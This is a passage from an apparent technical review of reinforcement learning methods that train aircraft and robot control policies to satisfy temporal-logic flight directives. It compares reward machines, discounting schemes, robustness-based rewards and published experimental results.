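A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward on each transition. Alur and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward. For the directive, the simplest machine gives a reward of 1 when H changes from "not reached" to "reached" and 0 on every other transition. Because "reached" never changes back, a flight can receive the reward only once, and circling just outside H gives no reward.

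Alur and colleagues describe the approach that most of this research follows. It translates the formula into an automaton, forms the product of the automaton and the environment, attaches rewards to the product's transitions and runs a standard learning algorithm. A common choice is Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step.

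A single reward at H is hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and may never reach H, so every flight may score 0, leaving the algorithm no basis for ranking policies. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) add a reward for progress. They estimate the distance from the current state to the region that triggers the next useful transition, then add the approximate distances between the remaining regions. In q0 this is the distance to the ridge plus the distance from the ridge to H, and in q1 it is only the distance to H. They design the added reward so that it doesn't change which policies are best. The distance estimate ignores obstacles, though, so it doesn't include any detour needed to avoid area R.

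### Formulas about flights that never end

Some formulas have no verdict on any finite record, such as `G F atH`, which requires an aircraft to keep returning to H forever. Automata for infinite sequences, called ω-automata, need a different acceptance rule because an infinite run has no last state. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices. As the robot visits one office and then the other, the automaton moves around a ring of three states, passing through the accepting state on each lap.

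A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. This condition suits formulas such as `F G atH`, which requires the aircraft to eventually stay at H forever and so be away from H only finitely often.

A deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the trace determines every move, can't express `F G atH`. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which allows optional jumps between certain states, and makes each jump an extra action for the policy. For `F G atH`, taking the jump commits the policy to never leaving H again. A policy that jumps too early can't undo the jump in that training run, but it can wait longer in the next.

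Real flights end, so an ordinary finite automaton is enough, and its last state shows whether the flight satisfied the formula. But formulas written for infinite runs can change meaning on finite records. Under the finite-record convention from the first section, `G F atH` requires only that the aircraft is at H at the last entry, because no visit can come after it. A commander who wants a patrol has to specify how often the aircraft must return.

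### Why a discounted reward can prefer the riskier route

The reward machine for the directive gives a reward only for success, but with a discount factor below 1, training may not produce the policy most likely to succeed. Suppose that a 200-second route to H succeeds 60% of the time, a 300-second route succeeds 95% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. The shorter route scores 0.60 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.080 and the longer one 0.95 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.047. Training therefore favors the shorter route, although it fails eight times as often.

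| Discount per second | 200 seconds, 60% success | 300 seconds, 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| 0.999 | 0.491 | 0.704 |
| 1 (none) | 0.600 | 0.950 |

The ranking of these two routes reverses at a discount of about 0.9954. If the safer route took 1,000 seconds longer instead of 100, the discount would have to exceed 0.9995, and 0.999 would again favour the riskier route. The discount also applies at each decision, so how often the policy acts matters. A policy that chooses ten actions a second makes 2,000 choices in 200 seconds, and with a discount of 0.99 per action, even a certain arrival is then worth about two billionths of its undiscounted value.

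A penalty for failure helps only if the designer picks the right size. Suppose that every failure on either route is a rule violation at 100 seconds. With a penalty of 1, the shorter route scores −0.066 and the longer, safer route scores +0.028, so training favors the safer route. With a penalty of 5, the safer route scores −0.045. Both routes then score below a policy that circles near its starting point forever, which scores 0 because it never breaks a rule and never reaches H.

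Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards avoids the problem in general. If a designer picks a reward machine and a discount factor below 1 without knowing the probabilities, then in some environments there are probabilities for which the highest-scoring policy is not the one most likely to reach the goal. In their counterexample, which resembles the two routes, one action reaches the goal at once but sometimes fails permanently, and the other is certain to reach it but may take a very long time. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so a bigger automaton wouldn't help, and it carries over to safety rules.

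A designer who knows more about the environment can avoid the theorem's limitation. If no two routes differ in duration by more than 300 seconds, any discount of 0.99997 or above guarantees that the preferred route's success rate is at least 99% of the best route's. However, learning usually becomes slower and noisier as the discount approaches 1.

### Ways to remove the mismatch

For flights of limited length, the simplest remedy is not to discount rewards. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a fixed reward the first time the automaton reaches an accepting state. They prove that the expected total reward equals that amount times the probability of success, so a policy with a higher expected total is also more likely to satisfy the specification. With a reward of 1, the two routes have expected totals of 0.60 and 0.95.

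This result requires that once the automaton reaches an accepting state, it stays in one. The directive's automaton doesn't meet this condition because an aircraft that has reached H can still enter area R, which moves the automaton from q3 to `failed`. A policy could therefore receive its reward at H and then enter R without penalty. Ending the flight at H fixes this, as does giving the reward at the last entry instead.

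For operations without a natural end, Alur and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step over unlimited time. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step after the aircraft first reaches H, the expected average is the probability of reaching H, however long that takes. A similar machine works for safety rules. But they prove that no single machine that reads only propositions works for `G F atH` in every environment, because an average depends on how often the aircraft returns to H, while the formula only requires it to keep returning. They left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could do better. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes a translation from LTL to average rewards that preserves optimality.

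Bozkurt and colleagues keep discounting but use two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γB and are discounted by γB, while all other states give no reward and are discounted by γ. They prove that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1, provided that γ approaches 1 much faster than γB does.

A patrol shows why the second factor, γ, has to be so close to 1. Suppose γB is 0.99 and an aircraft is at H for one step in every 60, forever. It satisfies `G F atH`, so its value should be 1. With γ = 0.9999 the value is 0.63, and with γ = 0.999999 it is 0.994. An aircraft that returns only once in 3,600 steps also satisfies the formula, but its value is 0.74 even with γ = 0.999999. A policy that returns every 60 steps but succeeds only 80% of the time has a higher value, 0.80.

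For any given finite environment, some γ below 1 is close enough to 1, but the designer doesn't know which value that is. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews schemes of this type, starting with one from 2014 that attached rewards to Rabin automata. In all of them, the trained policy becomes optimal for the formula only as the settings approach a limit that no training run can reach.

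### What a policy can learn from a finite number of flights

Even with a perfect reward, a policy learns from a limited number of simulated flights. Yang and colleagues asked for which LTL formulas a training algorithm can be guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a PAC algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Both requirements must hold in every environment.

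They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Reach H within 300 steps" is finitary, but `F atH` and `G ¬inR` are not.

Their argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. A flying version is an aircraft that waits outside controlled airspace and can call one of two controllers at each step. Each call gets an answer with probability p. One controller always answers by clearing the aircraft to H, and the other always answers by sending it home for good. A policy that keeps calling the right controller satisfies `F atH` with certainty, however small p is. But until some call gets an answer during training, the algorithm has no evidence about which controller is which, and it can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number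 of samples:

`N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)`

For δ = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p is 1 in 100, about 2,300 if it is 1 in 1,000 and about 2.3 million if it is 1 in a million. Since p is unknown in advance, no fixed number of samples is enough. They also tested several published algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on small environments of this kind. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

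Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability rules. Yang and colleagues describe this result as a weaker version of their own theorem. The problem is that tiny errors grow without limit over infinite time. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of entering area R each second will almost surely enter it eventually, so it fails `G ¬inR`, even though its chance of entering R on a ten-minute flight is only 0.06%.

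Both results apply to algorithms with no prior knowledge of the environment's probabilities. Yang and colleagues point to work that restores the guarantee when the smallest transition probability in the environment is known. Another option is an algorithm that reports the best ε it could achieve, though this may be 1, which is worthless. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for the weaker goal of optimality in the limit of unlimited training.

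If no flight lasts longer than 600 one-second steps, every clause of a flight directive is finitary, and the positive half of the theorem applies. But that half covers only environments with finite numbers of states and actions. It doesn't cover a neural network that takes in continuous altitudes or camera images, so the evidence for such a policy has to come from test flights.

### Choosing among aircraft controllers

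Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, trained policies for simulated aircraft that follow a leader. ω-regular constraints are rules that an ω-automaton can express, including all LTL formulas. At each step, the policy chooses between two existing controllers, a safe one (S) and an experimental one (U), rather than steering the aircraft itself. It earns 1 point for each step on U. The simulation uses a simplified model of motion.

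The policy must satisfy the hard constraint with probability 1. In the simplest scenario, the aircraft must stay more than 100 units from the leader and reach a target region near it. A second scenario adds two obstacles. In the third, two aircraft must both visit the target region infinitely often, but they can't be in it together without breaking the separation rule. Since training flights have a fixed length, the simulator replaces "infinitely often" with a random stopping rule. Each time both aircraft have visited the region, the flight ends in success with some probability, and otherwise the count of visits starts again.

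They first prove that a best policy may not exist. In their example, a policy earns reward on each lap of a loop and must eventually leave for a goal where it earns nothing more. Any policy that leaves would have earned more by flying one more lap first, and a policy that never leaves breaks the rule. Compliant policies can still come as close as desired to the unreachable maximum reward. A deadline would solve the problem by limiting the number of laps.

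For training, they turn the constraint into a penalty of

`r′ = −r_max / ((1 − γ) γᵀ)`

where r_max is the most a policy can earn in one step and T is the longest possible flight. The policy receives it for violating separation, or for not having met the target requirement by time T. After discounting, the penalty is at least as large as all the reward that a flight could ever earn, so no violating flight can score above zero. Loitering is no escape either, because a flight that never reaches the target also incurs the penalty. The size of this penalty doesn't by itself rule out a policy that violates the constraint rarely, however, because a 1% chance of the penalty costs only about 1% of the maximum reward.

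The table shows the share of flights in which each method's best policy met the target requirement without violating separation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard learning algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) treats violations as a separate cost instead of subtracting them from the reward.

| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft, two obstacles | Two aircraft |
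|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for separation only | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| PPO, full penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SAC, full penalty | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CPO | 100% | 0% | 12% |

In the two-aircraft scenario, SAC kept both aircraft away from the target and used U on every step. CPO sent both aircraft in, which sometimes worked and otherwise broke the separation rule. PPO lost some reward by complying. With the full penalty, it used U on 53%, 89% and 59% of steps in the three scenarios, compared with 78%, 94% and 99% when only separation counted.

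The perfect scores are encouraging but come from a favourable test. For the last three rows of the table, Zeitler and colleagues selected the policy with the highest success rate, which tends to inflate the score. For the first row they selected the policy with the highest reward, so the gap between that row and the others may be overstated. Their training curves average over 100 random starting conditions, and if the table does too, 100 successes out of 100 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. CPO also trained on about 2 million simulator interactions and the others on about 8 million, although CPO's results had mostly stopped improving.

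### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

When a single reward combines a penalty for violations with a bonus for reaching the goal, the two compete. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) separates them by splitting the automaton into rules and goals. For each automaton state, the method collects the transitions that lead to states from which success is impossible, and the conditions on those transitions must stay false while the automaton is in that state. The remaining transitions give the next goals.

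Applying this method to the directive would give the condition `¬inR ∧ (high ∨ past)` in q0 and only `¬inR` in q1, with H as the goal in both. The altitude floor would therefore stop applying at the ridge without anyone programming the change.

The policy receives its current goals as part of its input, which allows hindsight experience replay. If a training flight aims for H and ends up somewhere else, the algorithm also uses it as an example of how to reach that other place, so failed flights still provide useful rewards. A second network predicts the smallest safety margin, measured by robustness, over the rest of the flight. The policy picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with a positive predicted margin.

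Manganaris and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a quadcopter, a point that moves in a plane and a four-legged robot. They trained five policies per task, each from a different random seed and with 5 million interactions, and tested each policy on 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. The unsafe regions, like area R, existed only in the specification and were not physical obstacles. One of the two comparison methods used a reward machine with extra rewards for progress, and ended a training episode when the policy broke a rule. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trained a separate policy for each goal and deducted 1,000 points for each unsafe step.

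| Quadcopter task | New method | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach g1, then g2 | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Reach g1 and g2 in any order | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Reach g1, never enter o1 | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Stay out of o1 until g1, then reach g2 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternate between g1 and g2 forever, never enter o1 | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth task most resembles the directive's altitude floor, since the restriction ends when the aircraft reaches a certain place. The last percentage is the share of flights that stayed safe and completed at least one full loop, because no finite flight can show that a loop continues forever.

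The comparison methods fail almost completely on the tasks with an unsafe region, which fits the earlier point about discounting. If a violation only ends the flight, the policy loses the future reward, which is discounted to very little when the goal is far away. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the reward machine's 0% on the tasks without an unsafe region to a different cause, the difficulty of reaching goals reliably when rewards come late.

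In a further experiment, removing hindsight experience replay lowered the average success rate over all three systems, excluding the looping task, from 91.5% to 12.9%. In another, replacing the prediction of the smallest margin with the more usual sum of future costs lowered success on the tasks with safety rules from 75.4% to 4.6%.

Results also depended on the random seed. On the fourth task, the policies for the moving point had an average success rate of 60% over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. Those figures are possible only if three policies succeeded every time and two failed every time. A developer would therefore have to test each trained policy individually, since the method's average would be a poor guide to how any one of them performs.

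Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best compliant policy, assuming finite numbers of states and actions and unlimited training. The method handles only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent, which excludes `F G atH`. They tested the quadcopter only in simulation. Their one hardware test used a policy trained in simulation to move a robot arm through three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then ran successfully on the real arm.

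## How are deadlines and numerical limits trained into a policy?

The automaton in the previous section left out the directive's five-minute limit because an LTL automaton has no clock. It also reduced altitude to a true-or-false proposition, so the policy received the same penalty for a 5-foot dip as for a 500-foot one. Robustness, the signed margin by which a trace satisfies an STL formula, reflects both the deadline and the size of the error, and researchers soon tried using it directly as a reward.

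### Robustness as a reward

The first well-known proposal was *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016). According to *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), its method handled short tasks with discrete states and formulas with two layers of temporal operators. At about the same time, *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta) proposed truncated LTL, which has numerical comparisons but no time windows. Truncated LTL formulas are evaluated on a finite trace, so the robustness score can be the reward at the end of a training flight.

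The score takes the minimum for "and" and "always" and the maximum for "or" and "eventually". For the directive, it is the smallest of three margins: the lowest altitude before the ridge minus 3,000 feet, 1 nautical mile minus the closest distance to H within 300 seconds, and the closest distance to area R. Using this score as the only reward causes four problems.

### Margins in different units

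As the first section showed, mixed units distort the score. A flight that clears the floor by 40 feet and area R by 0.3 nautical miles, and passes 0.2 nautical miles from H for a margin of 0.8, scores 0.3, the margin for R. In training, its score would stay the same if it climbed to a clearance of 400 feet or sank to a clearance of 6 inches. Violations are also distorted, since a flight that is 1 foot too low scores −1, worse than the −0.9 of a flight that goes 0.9 nautical miles inside R.

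Dividing altitudes by 500 feet and distances by 2 nautical miles changes the margins to 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40, which makes altitude the tightest constraint. Dividing altitudes by 100 feet instead gives 0.40 for altitude, and R is the tightest again. None of these choices changes the sign of the score, so they don't affect whether a finished flight passes. But the scale determines which clause the policy improves first, and the directive gives no basis for choosing a scale.

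### Only the worst moment counts

Even with sensible scales, the minimum reflects only the clause with the lowest margin. Early in training, an aircraft might get no closer than 5 nautical miles to H, for a scaled margin of −2, and also cross the ridge 200 feet too low, for a margin of −0.4. The flight scores −2, and it would still score −2 if the policy corrected its altitude. Altitude affects the score only once the aircraft comes within 1.8 nautical miles of H, and by then the policy may have settled on a route through the low gap.

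The same happens over time, because "always" scores a flight by its worst second and "eventually" by its best. Changes at any other second don't affect the score. Researchers call this masking or shadowing. Because the algorithm receives the score only at the end of the flight, it must also work out which of several hundred actions were responsible for it.

### A deadline requires memory

Two aircraft may reach the same point, 4 nautical miles from H, one at 100 seconds and the other at 290. The first can still meet the deadline and the second almost certainly can't, but a policy that receives only current observations responds to both in the same way. The score for the two-minute hold at H depends on up to seven minutes of flight.

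Aksaray and colleagues appended recent history to the policy's state. The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. On a map of 100 cells where an aircraft can stay put or move in four directions, there are up to 62,500 histories five steps long and about 195 million ten steps long. A neural network doesn't need a table entry for each, but it still has to learn which of its many inputs matter.

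### A high average margin can hide frequent violations

Training maximises average reward, so a policy rewarded for robustness can earn more while satisfying the directive less often. For example, a route that satisfies the directive on 90% of flights with a margin of 0.05, and misses by 0.05 on the rest, has an average robustness of 0.04. A route that satisfies it on only 60% of flights with a margin of 0.5, and misses by 0.2 on the rest, averages 0.22, so training on robustness favours the second route. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximise expected robustness for this reason.

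### Smoothed and alternative measures

Several groups have replaced the minimum with a function that responds to every clause. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, compare the main candidates and add one of their own, designed specifically as a reward. They also cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas (2020) that no rule for "and" can be smooth, have the correct sign for every flight, and return the common value when all its inputs are equal.

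The table shows the value of each formula for the flight above, whose scaled margins are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40, and for a second flight. The second flight is identical except that it is 40 feet too low, which makes its first margin −0.08. The settings are Singh and Saha's.

| Rule for "and" | Compliant flight | 40 feet too low | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.08 | −0.08 | Any signal from the other clauses |
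| Log-sum-exp | −0.90 | −0.96 | The correct sign |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.20 | −0.03 | Smoothness |
| SoftMax | 0.08 | −0.08 | Smoothness |
| Singh and Saha's measure | 0.20 | +0.13 | The correct sign |

Log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the minimum:

`−(1/β) · log( e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₙ) )`

With β = 1, the measure gives the compliant flight a negative score. With β = 10, the two scores become +0.04 and −0.09, which have the correct signs, but a larger β also brings back the masking. Singh and Saha classify the measure as not relieving masking at all, but the formula they print passes their own test, which is whether the combined score rises when one of several equal margins improves.

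The arithmetic-geometric mean uses a geometric mean of the margins while every clause holds. Once any clause fails, it averages only the failures. In the example, its score drops abruptly from 0.17 to 0 as the altitude margin shrinks to zero. SoftMax, a weighted average that gives the worst margin the most weight, keeps the right sign but barely differs from the minimum here.

Singh and Saha's measure is an average with a deduction for unevenness:

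`( ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ) ) / n`

Here δ is the gap between the largest and smallest margins, erf is a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and μ is 0.3. They also smooth δ. If all the margins have the same sign, so does the score, but if the signs are mixed, the score can have the wrong sign. In the example, the aircraft could be about 180 feet below the floor before the score turned negative. "Always" has the same weakness, since it is an "and" over time. A flight with 59 samples 100 feet above the floor and one 500 feet below it scores 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a flight without the dip.

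Singh and Saha reply that a reward only has to rank behaviour, and that a policy can learn to behave well even when its score has the wrong sign. This is reasonable if the trained policy is then judged by the ordinary definition, as theirs is. The argument is less reassuring for a hard limit such as the altitude floor, because the policy can accept a brief violation in exchange for a larger margin elsewhere.

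The tests used six simulated robots that run, hop, walk or swim, and none of these movements resembles flight. A typical formula requires a walker to reach a certain speed within 15 time steps while keeping its height and body angle within limits for 20 steps. The safety column gives the number of test runs, out of 100, in which the robot kept within those limits. It doesn't include whether the robot reached its speed in time, so it isn't a satisfaction rate for the whole formula.

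| Robot | Minimum: distance, safe runs | SoftMax: distance, safe runs | New measure: distance, safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.1, 99 | 14.0, 100 | 17.3, 100 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 35.0, 99 | 38.6, 100 | 85.0, 100 |
| Two-legged walker | 8.6, 99 | −4.5, 94 | 18.7, 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6, 100 | 0.1, 3 | 7.2, 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7, 99 | 7.9, 100 | 26.8, 100 |

The sixth robot, a two-dimensional cheetah, had no safety rule and also ran furthest with the new measure. The robots went much further with the new measure without breaking their limits more often, but the ordinary minimum had already kept them within limits on at least 99 runs in 100. The evidence therefore supports faster learning of the goal but not better compliance.

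The comparison also favours the new measure somewhat. Singh and Saha tuned its two settings on these robots but took the other measures' settings from earlier papers. With β = 1, log-sum-exp subtracts about 3 from an "always" over 20 samples, several times the height margins involved. Singh and Saha's policies also receive only the current state, although the reward depends on up to 20 earlier steps. That may do little harm with such short windows, but it would be a bigger problem with a five-minute deadline.

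### Choosing the times before training the flying

Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), by Meng and colleagues, keeps the definition of robustness unchanged and removes the uncertainty about when each thing should happen. It first splits a formula into places to reach and conditions to maintain, each with a time attached. For example, "eventually" becomes "be there at time τ", where τ is a variable within the window.

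For the directive, the method would need two such variables, the time of crossing the ridge and the time of reaching H. If it chose 170 and 280 seconds, the policy's task would be to stay out of the airspace below 3,000 feet until second 170, be past the ridge then, be at H at second 280 and stay out of R throughout. This drops the option of never crossing the ridge, which is harmless because H lies beyond it. With the times fixed, the policy can receive a reward at every step. The reward has terms for being close to the current goal, reaching each goal and finishing without a violation, and a penalty for breaking prohibitions. The robustness of the whole flight counts only at the end.

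The policy receives the chosen times as inputs, along with the current time, the number of goals reached and a flag for each prohibition, so it doesn't need the flight history. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward a set of times will lead to. During training, the algorithm draws some sets of times at random, some by a search guided by the critic and some from a store of the most successful sets so far. In testing, the algorithm picks the set the critic rates highest, and the policy flies that set once. When the instruction is to hold in a region, the progress counter checks only that the aircraft is inside at the start and end of the holding period, so an aircraft that left and came back would still advance to the next goal. The closeness reward discourages this, and the final robustness score would reveal it.

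Meng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five systems: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. For each system they wrote ten formulas, trained with seven random seeds and tested from 512 starting states. The five comparison methods were:

- a recurrent network, which carries its own memory from step to step, trained on robustness;
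- an evolutionary search over network weights, also scored by robustness;
- training that follows the gradient of a smoothed robustness through a model of the system;
- Aksaray and colleagues' method, extended to hold the whole flight history;
- a later method that keeps flags for parts of the formula instead of the history, and handles only two layers.

TGPO satisfied 86.46% of the quadcopter tasks and 61.57% of the four-legged robot's tasks, where most of the comparison methods were below 10%. On the moving point, the simplest system, it satisfied 87.53%, against 84.11% for the extended version of Aksaray and colleagues' method. The test favored the other methods, which got ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO got one.

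A further experiment on the moving point separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the memory. "Robustness" in the table is the score at the end of the flight.

| Memory given to the policy | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty for violations | 46.85% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty, closeness to the next goal | 84.59% |
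| Time only | Robustness, penalty, closeness to the next goal | 47.51% |
| None | Robustness, penalty, closeness to the next goal | 11.43% |
| Time and flags | All terms | 88.99% |

Either the wrong reward or missing memory alone reduced success to about 11%, even on a system as simple as a moving point. When the algorithm chose times only by the critic-guided search, success was 53.79%, compared with 80.33% when it chose them at random. Meng and colleagues suggest that the search narrows its choices too early in training.

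The quadcopter tasks are the closest match to the directive in these four papers. They include visiting regions within time windows, staying in a region for a set time, avoiding obstacles, and staying out of one region until the aircraft has visited another, which has the same form as the altitude floor. But the flights last only 10 seconds, the model as printed has no wind, and about one flight in seven still fails. The longest tasks, on the moving point, had 1,000 steps, whereas a five-minute directive at the quadcopter's rate of ten steps a second has 3,000. Meng and colleagues also exclude formulas that contain "or" or put an "eventually" inside an "always". That rules out `G (call → F[0, 30 s] readback)` and most other rules about responding to a controller.

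### Clocks inside a reward machine

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai add clocks to the LTL reward machine, mainly to handle rules of that kind. Take the rule that every low-altitude alert must be followed within 30 seconds by a return to 3,000 feet, `G (alert → F[0, 30 s] (h ≥ 3000))`. An alert at second 10 sets a deadline at second 40, and another at second 25 sets a deadline at second 55. The machine keeps a list of these obligations, each with its own clock and a record of its progress. The policy receives this list as part of its input, in place of the flight history.

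An "and" splits the machine into copies that must all succeed, so the alert rule creates one copy for the current obligation and another that keeps checking for new alerts. The copies share the reward, which comes from time spent in accepting states, as in the two-discount scheme that Bozkurt and a different team published in 2019.

Numerical margins are expressed as probabilities. For a 3,000-foot minimum altitude, the probability could rise linearly from 0 at 2,950 feet to 1 at 3,050, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at exactly 3,000. An aircraft at 3,040 feet would then count as 90% compliant. Climbing another 10 feet would make it fully compliant, but climbing further would add nothing, which is closer to what a commander wants than plain robustness is.

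In the experiments the list holds at most 50 clocks, and the machine treats any more as a failure. At ten samples a second, an alert that stayed on for five seconds would open 50 clocks. Merging clocks that started close together would help, but Bozkurt and colleagues leave this for future work.

They prove that a policy whose expected total reward is the maximum, 1, satisfies the formula with certainty. But the proof requires the full reward at every step, and the machine gives none while a goal is unmet. For "reach H within five minutes", any aircraft that doesn't start at H therefore scores below 1, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. They also set both discounts to 0.99 in the experiments, although their theory uses unequal values.

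The five tasks were standard simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of four arms or hands, none of which resembles flight. In each, the formula concerned a single number, such as the horizontal position of a fingertip. The "partial" formula required the number to go above 3, then below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The "full" formula also required it to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either target. The comparison methods trained on robustness and received either the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the number or a recurrent network's memory.

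On the partial formula, the new method reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and outperformed the other methods in every simulation except one arm, where the others were competitive. On the full formula, the other methods' rates fell substantially, while Bozkurt and colleagues describe their own method's as "optimal or near-optimal". They report results as learning curves over five seeds, with no table of rates. They smoothed the curves with a filter that keeps the highest of several neighbouring values, which makes every method look better than a typical policy from the same training run.

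A version with true-or-false propositions satisfied the formulas about as often, though usually with smaller margins. In these tasks, then, the policy complied because of the clocks and the automaton, and using numerical margins mostly helped it comply by more.

### Turning the formula into a moving region

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) fixes both the times and the route before training starts. It uses a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For the directive, the tube might be a band of altitudes from 3,100 to 3,700 feet that passes over the ridge, bends around R and reaches H at second 280. Earlier methods by Jagtap and other colleagues construct the tube, and reinforcement learning then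 trains the policy to follow it.

If the tube is a sphere with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is

`k · ( r(t) − distance from c(t) )`

The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. The policy needs only the current state and the time. Masking disappears because every second of the flight earns its own reward, and the tube's motion encodes the deadline.

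The reward for a box-shaped tube adds up the margins in each dimension, so, unlike with the sphere, a good margin in one dimension can offset a violation in another. With the scales used earlier, an aircraft 50 feet below the band (−0.1) but 0.5 nautical miles inside the sideways limits (+0.25) earns +0.15, although it is outside the tube. Jagabathula and colleagues give each dimension its own weight, and the size of those weights determines how much violation can be offset this way.

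The tube is fixed before the flight starts, so it can't depend on events such as a radio call or a low-altitude alert. It comes from the formula rather than from a model of the aircraft, so it could move faster than the aircraft can fly.

Jagabathula and colleagues present three case studies. A wheeled robot had to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35 while avoiding obstacles. A cart had to swing up a pole, balance it and visit two places on schedule. A spacecraft had to pass through either of two regions between seconds 7 and 8 and arrive at a third between seconds 14 and 15 while avoiding an obstacle. The spacecraft case is the closest to flight, though it involves no aerodynamics. Training took about an hour for the robot and 15 minutes for each of the others.

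Jagabathula and colleagues plot trajectories that meet each specification but give no satisfaction rates or number of trials. They compare their method with earlier ones mainly by a checklist of features. In the spacecraft example, however, an earlier controller computed directly from the tube exceeded the limit on control effort, while the learned policy stayed within it. The cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it was supposed to be at the first of its two places. A trajectory that leaves the tube can still satisfy the formula, but the tube no longer guarantees that it will. They regard the smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail outright at the boundary, but acknowledge that such an excursion could end in a collision in a safety-critical setting.

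## Can one policy follow a rule it first receives in flight?

The methods in the last two sections train a separate policy for each formula, which takes too long when a commander gives a directive a minute before it applies. Meng and colleagues report that a training run for one formula on one simulated system took between 5 and 90 minutes. Even the fastest run would use up the five minutes that the directive allows for reaching H.

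A specification-conditioned policy avoids the wait for retraining by taking the formula as an input alongside its observations. Its developers train it once on a very large number of formulas, aiming for it to learn what the parts of a formula mean so that it can follow combinations that were not in its training.

Another option is to do without a trained policy and speed up the search for a solution. Arias and Sun (2024), in *Multi-Task Learning for Few-Shot Online Adaptation under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first compute one sequence of controls that works on average for 25 variants of a task. When a new variant arrives, an optimizer starts from that sequence. Their first test system was a weight on a spring with five timed rules, such as keeping its position at 9 or above from second 4 to second 6. The first stage needed about 140 iterations to make the average robustness positive.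 Adapting to ten new variants took 9 iterations to reach a positive average, or 20 when the numbers in the rules changed more. A positive average doesn't mean that all ten variants complied, and the variants had the same clauses with different numbers. The method also needs a mathematical model of the system.

### Rewriting the formula during the flight

Conditioning on a formula brings back the memory problem, because the directive is the same before and after the ridge. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) solve this in *LTL2Action* by rewriting the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. If q holds now, `p U q` becomes "true"; if neither p nor q holds, it becomes "false"; otherwise it stays the same. Weak until follows the same rule. For the directive without its deadline and the invented flight from the first section, the rewriting goes as follows.

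| Minute | True propositions | What remains of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | `high` | `(high W past) ∧ F atH ∧ G ¬inR` |
| 3 | `high`, `past` | `F atH ∧ G ¬inR` |
| 4 | `past` | `F atH ∧ G ¬inR` |
| 5 | `past`, `atH` | `G ¬inR` |

The remaining formula carries the same information as the automaton's states q0, q1 and q3, so the policy needs no other memory.

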